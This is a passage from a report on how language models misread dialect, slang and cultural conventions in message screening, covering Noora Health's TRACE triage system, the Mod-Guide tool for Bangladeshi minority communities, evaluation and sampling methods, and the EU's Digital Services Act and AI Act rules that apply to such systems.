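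Her review is worthwhile because a joke can lead to an arrest, as it did in Tennessee. But it also leads to 18 missed threats in each group, and pupils in the second group still face three times as many wrongful reports. To close that gap, the company would have to improve how its model reads their dialect.

### Noora Health's rules

Noora Health, a non-profit that works with hospitals in nine Indian states, uses a model to help its nurses spot emergencies in WhatsApp messages, a use that the evidence supports better. The nurses answer more than 50,000 medical questions a month, mostly from new and expectant mothers and their families. Jagga and colleagues, most of whom work at Noora Health, describe two versions of the system.

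The first version gave a model each message with a list of danger signs and asked whether it was an emergency. Nurses could correct the answer, but to find out why the model had gone wrong, staff had to read its reasoning one message at a time. Every change to the prompt also called for a full new evaluation. In June 2026, Noora replaced this with a system called TRACE, which works in three steps:

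1. A model translates the message into English.
2. A model picks out the symptoms, using a vocabulary in which clinicians matched 745 phrases that patients use to 184 standard symptoms. It also notes facts about the patient, such as how far along her pregnancy is.
3. An ordinary program applies 231 rules written by clinicians and decides whether the case is an emergency. It also uses the patient's stored record.

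A single symptom, such as a seizure, is enough for 141 of the rules. The other 90 also require a second symptom or a fact about the patient. For example, burning urination in pregnancy becomes an emergency if the woman also has a fever. The message "Bachcha move nahi kar raha" (the baby isn't moving) indicates an emergency in the second or third trimester but not in the first, when women don't normally feel movement yet.

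The researchers compared four systems on 427 real messages, 147 of which were emergencies. Two clinicians had labelled every message, and the senior clinician's label counted when they disagreed. They agreed on 83 percent of the full dataset (kappa 0.63), even though they shared a protocol. The counts in this table were calculated from the published rates.

| System | Emergencies found (of 147) | False alarms (of 280) | Recall | Precision | F1 |
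|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model with a list of danger signs | 83 | 44 | 0.565 | 0.654 | 0.606 |
| Model with the clinicians' rules in its prompt | 123 | 87 | 0.837 | 0.586 | 0.689 |
| TRACE without facts inferred from the message | 119 | 71 | 0.810 | 0.626 | 0.706 |
| TRACE | 119 | 73 | 0.810 | 0.620 | 0.702 |

TRACE found 36 more emergencies than the first version and raised 29 more false alarms, which is acceptable for a service whose nurses check the flags. Most of the gain came from the explicit rules, since putting them in the model's prompt worked about as well as TRACE. The first version lacked the decision tree that clinicians kept in their heads, which no model could have learned from a list of danger signs.

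Having the model infer facts about the patient from her message brought no measurable gain. Context may still matter, though. According to the paper, the rules could still draw on each patient's record and the type of care she had signed up for, which may have held most of the facts they needed.

Separating the steps made mistakes easier to trace. One message said that a pregnant woman's blood pressure had risen to 167. The model correctly identified severe hypertension, but the rule covered only women already registered as high-risk, so the clinicians needed to widen it. Another patient wrote that the operation date had passed and nine months were complete. She implied that her baby was overdue but named no symptom, and the vocabulary had no entry for an overdue baby. A third patient asked what to do about swelling on an unborn baby's lungs, and the model recorded that the mother had trouble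 breathing. No rule could fix this misreading, so it went to the engineers.

By the time of the paper, TRACE had sorted 152,421 messages and flagged 28,535 of them, or 18.7 percent. Nurses marked 17.8 percent of the flags as unnecessary and didn't report more missed emergencies than before. Clinicians had added 48 rules.

These figures look much better than those from the test, in which 38 percent of the flags were wrong. TRACE flagged 26 percent of the non-emergencies in the test, which is more than the share of all messages it flagged in use. So the test messages were probably harder than everyday ones, or the system changed after the test. Nurses also correct labels under time pressure, and Jagga and colleagues don't treat the nurses' corrections as definitive. Missed emergencies are even harder to count, because a nurse has to notice them first.

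The test can't show whether TRACE works equally well in every language. Recall ranged from 0.73 in Punjabi to 0.87 in Telugu, but the Punjabi figure comes from 11 emergencies, and the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.45 to 1. It is also not yet known whether the system improves patients' health, which Noora plans to study in a randomised trial of its whole WhatsApp service.

Even so, this is good evidence for using a model to help order a queue under similar conditions. TRACE never writes to patients, and nurses and doctors make the final decision.

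### Explanations from two communities in Bangladesh

Noora's clinicians could write rules because they largely agreed on what an emergency is, but no such protocol exists for what a minority finds insulting. For *Mod-Guide*, Das, Alam and colleagues (2026) therefore collected explanations. For a month, 11 Hindus and 11 members of the Chakma, an Indigenous people, shared posts that hurt them but that the Bengali Muslim majority tended to consider harmless, and explained why the posts hurt. This produced 132 examples, 53 about Hindus and 79 about the Chakma.

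The researchers' tool stores these examples and explanations as short passages. When someone enters a post, the tool finds the two most similar passages and gives them to GPT-4 along with the post. This technique, retrieval-augmented generation, lets a community add or correct an explanation without retraining the model. A moderator can also look up the passages GPT-4 was given for an answer.

Some people wanted the army to leave the hills, where most Chakma live. In one post, a Bengali user told them that they didn't even know how little they knew. GPT-4 found nothing insensitive in the post on its own, but called it dismissive when given the explanations. An expert from the Chakma community preferred the second reading.

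Retrieval didn't always help. Another post mocked people guarding idols in Hindu temples and ended by asking readers to call the writer if the idols needed breaking. In a country where mobs have attacked Hindus, that sounds like a threat. The tool flagged the post for implying disrespect and suggested more respectful wording, but its output left out the offer to break the idols. With or without retrieval, GPT-4 also missed an obscenity aimed at Indigenous women, written as a romanised Bengali abbreviation.

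The evaluation was small. Two experts compared answers to ten posts. GPT-4 also gave feedback in different roles, such as teacher or judge, and 15 other people chose the version they found most useful. A statistical test showed that retrieval changed GPT-4's answers, which doesn't necessarily mean it improved them.

The test posts also came from the same collection as the explanations, so the tool could retrieve the explanation of the post it was judging. Since community members had found every post insensitive, a system that flagged every post would have done well. A stronger test would use new posts, including harmless ones about temples and the army.

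Das and colleagues acknowledge that 22 people can't represent two communities. Their Hindu expert pointed out that some Hindu traditions reject idols too, so a tool that labelled all criticism of idols as anti-Hindu would misread some Hindus.

### Matching the remedy to the problem

| Problem | Remedy | Evidence so far | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model gets one message out of a conversation | Supply context | Good for slang; little tested on real threats | Privacy |
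| The model struggles with Latin letters | Convert the script | Good, especially when only uncertain messages get a second reading | Extra processing; confident mistakes remain |
| The model doesn't know a convention that insiders can explain | Retrieve explanations or write rules | Strong for Noora's rules, weak for Mod-Guide | Experts' time, and upkeep |
| The model doesn't know a convention that is easier to show than to explain | Train on local examples | Promising in one small model that learned taarof | Labelled examples, and retraining after each change |
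| Only the writer knows what the message means | Ask | Ordinary nursing practice; effect on models' accuracy unmeasured | Delay, and perhaps offence |
| The model is unsure, or the cost of a mistake is high | Pass the message to an insider | Insiders usually read better than screening models, but sometimes disagree | Staff time and distressing work |

(If the model knows a convention but doesn't use it, a line in the prompt may be enough, at some risk of stereotyping the writer.)

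An organisation that already holds the sentence around a slang term should give it to the model. That context helped the models that Denitto and Savoldi tested, and including it doesn't reduce the writer's privacy. Adding information about the writer is riskier, because a note that she is queer, meant to help the model interpret her message, may record something she has told nobody.

Reading earlier messages also raises a privacy problem, because other people wrote some of them. If staff at the monitoring company opened the ten messages before each flag, they would read up to 24,400 extra messages from pupils who write in the familiar dialect and up to 64,200 from the other group. Most of these would precede a harmless remark, so the group that the model misreads more often would also lose more privacy. The company could limit this loss by showing staff only two or three earlier messages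 at first and deleting them after the decision. A clinic has an easier choice, since patients gave it their due dates for this purpose.

Noora had enough labelled data to train a model on its own cases but chose not to. Training would have put the clinical policy into the model's weights, where the medical team could not read or edit it, and each new rule would have required retraining. The decision seems right for a protocol that gained 48 rules within months. Training makes more sense for a convention that changes slowly and that insiders follow but cannot put into words.

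In a clinic, the simplest way to clear up an ambiguous message is often to ask the patient who wrote it. Noora trains its nurses to ask patients for missing facts, although TRACE can't do so yet. The wording matters, because a patient who feels pushy asking for an appointment may write "I know the doctor is very busy" instead, and then politely say no when asked "Do you want an appointment?" An offer such as "The doctor is free at three, shall I put your name down?" is easier to accept. Asking works badly for threats, since a person who meant one can say it was a joke.

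Insiders can help only with the messages that reach them. Models are often confident when they are wrong, so a system that passes on only its uncertain readings will fail to send insiders some of its worst mistakes. Reviewing even a small share of messages can also take a lot of time. If 5 percent of 100,000 messages go to insiders and each takes a minute, they need about 83 hours.

### A test before launch

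Before acting on any of a model's readings, an organisation could run the model on real messages for a few weeks while staff work as usual, without seeing its answers. Insiders would then label a sample of the messages, also without seeing the model's answers. They should have the context that staff normally have, and should include several people from each part of the community, so that the labels show any disagreement between older and younger members.

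How many messages the sample needs depends mainly on how many real cases it contains. To estimate a recall of about *R* to within a margin *m*, with 95 percent confidence, takes roughly

*n* = 1.96² × *R* × (1 − *R*) ÷ *m²*

real cases. For a recall of about 0.8 and a margin of 5 percentage points, *n* is 246. Noora's 147 emergencies gave a range of 0.74 to 0.87, and its 13 emergencies in Kannada gave 0.54 to 1.

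If 0.5 percent of messages are threats, a random sample would need about 49,000 messages to contain 246 of them. Searching old records for real threats is a more practical way to measure recall. Because the threats an earlier program caught are likely to be the easy ones, the search must also include threats discovered by other means, such as a complaint or a phone call.

Measuring false alarms requires a separate random sample of ordinary messages. A thousand harmless messages in each dialect would be enough to distinguish a false-alarm rate of 2 percent from one of 6 percent. With the false-alarm rate, the miss rate and an estimate of how common real cases are, the organisation can work out what share of flags will be right, as in the table of threats. A test set like Noora's, in which a third of the messages were emergencies, would overstate that share if the error rates stayed the same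 in daily use, where emergencies are rarer.

Results by language may not show why a model fails, so insiders should also note what makes each message hard to read, such as spelling, slang, indirect requests, ritual politeness, hidden distress or jokes. Getting 246 real cases for each of these six difficulties in seven languages would take more than 10,000 cases, which few clinics will ever have. Twenty examples of each difficulty in each language are too few to tell a recall of 0.7 from one of 0.8, but enough to show, for example, that a model misses nearly every indirect request in Telugu. Reading the missed messages one by one will probably suggest a remedy sooner than calculating another score would.

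It also helps to agree beforehand what result would stop the launch, such as a false-alarm rate in any dialect more than 1.5 times the average. People who see the results before setting a limit can usually find a reason to accept them.

### Checks after launch

Corrections by staff, like those that Noora's nurses make, take little effort and arrive every day. But people correct a false alarm in front of them more reliably than a miss that nobody pointed out. To find the misses, insiders have to read a random sample of the messages that the model didn't flag.

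TRACE left 123,886 messages unflagged. Suppose clinicians read 1,000 of these, chosen at random, and found five emergencies. That would suggest about 620 missed emergencies in all, with a plausible range from 200 to 1,450. The range is wide, but it is far more informative than knowing that nurses reported no increase. Clinicians could narrow the range by reading another random sample every month.

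An organisation should also rerun its original test whenever the supplier changes the model, and add recent messages to the test as slang changes. At Noora, clinicians can add a rule without evaluating the model again, but a bad rule can cause false alarms. One rule treated any prolonged bleeding after a birth as an emergency, and wrongly flagged a woman who was still bleeding a month after a caesarean. Trying each new rule on a few hundred old messages would catch some of these mistakes, and this doesn't require running the model if the symptoms in those messages are already recorded.

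Platforms can compare how often moderators overturn removals in each language. A low rate of appeals is harder to interpret, because it may mean that the removals were right or that users couldn't read the appeal form.

### What European law requires

Article 42 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to report how many people moderate content in each official language of the member states. DFRLab's *Learning more about platforms from the first Digital Services Act transparency disclosures* (2023) explains that platforms must also report these moderators' qualifications, language skills, training and support. Article 42 also requires indicators of the accuracy of automated moderation for each official language. The European Commission says that these reports must appear at least every six months, and a standard format has applied since July 2025.

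Article 42 requires platforms to report their staffing but sets no minimum. It covers only official languages, so platforms don't have to say how many of their moderators read Arabic, Turkish or Tamil, although many people in Europe write in them. The number of moderators who read French also doesn't show whether any of them understand how teenagers in Marseille write.

The EU's AI Act bans systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. It classes other emotion recognition as high-risk, which brings further duties, and requires organisations to tell people when they use it on them. But the act defines emotion recognition as based on biometric data, which is data about a person's body or behaviour, such as their face or voice. Under the *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, the ban doesn't cover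 inferring emotion from the content of written text, but does cover inferring it from how someone types. The guidelines use the tone of an article as their example, but the same reasoning applies to a private message.

*Red Lines under EU AI Act*, an independent legal analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, interprets the ban the same way. The duty to tell people has the same limit, according to guidelines the European Commission (2026) issued in July. A European school could therefore use a model to look for sadness in pupils' words without breaking this ban, though data protection law would still apply.

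This distinction looks odd given one of the act's reasons for distrusting emotion recognition, which is that people express emotions differently across cultures and situations. That reason applies to a message such as "sawa tu" as much as to a smile.

The law is stricter about sorting messages by urgency. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) count systems as high-risk if they classify emergency calls, which may include text messages, prioritise emergency patients, or judge the urgency of chats with a mental health crisis service. This applies even if the system only alerts a person who then decides, so a European service like Noora's could well be high-risk although its nurses make the final decision. A tool that only transcribes calls and picks out keywords would not be high-risk.

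The final guidelines may differ from this May 2026 draft. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the duties for these uses apply from 2 December 2027. Systems built into regulated products, which can include medical devices, have until 2 August 2028.
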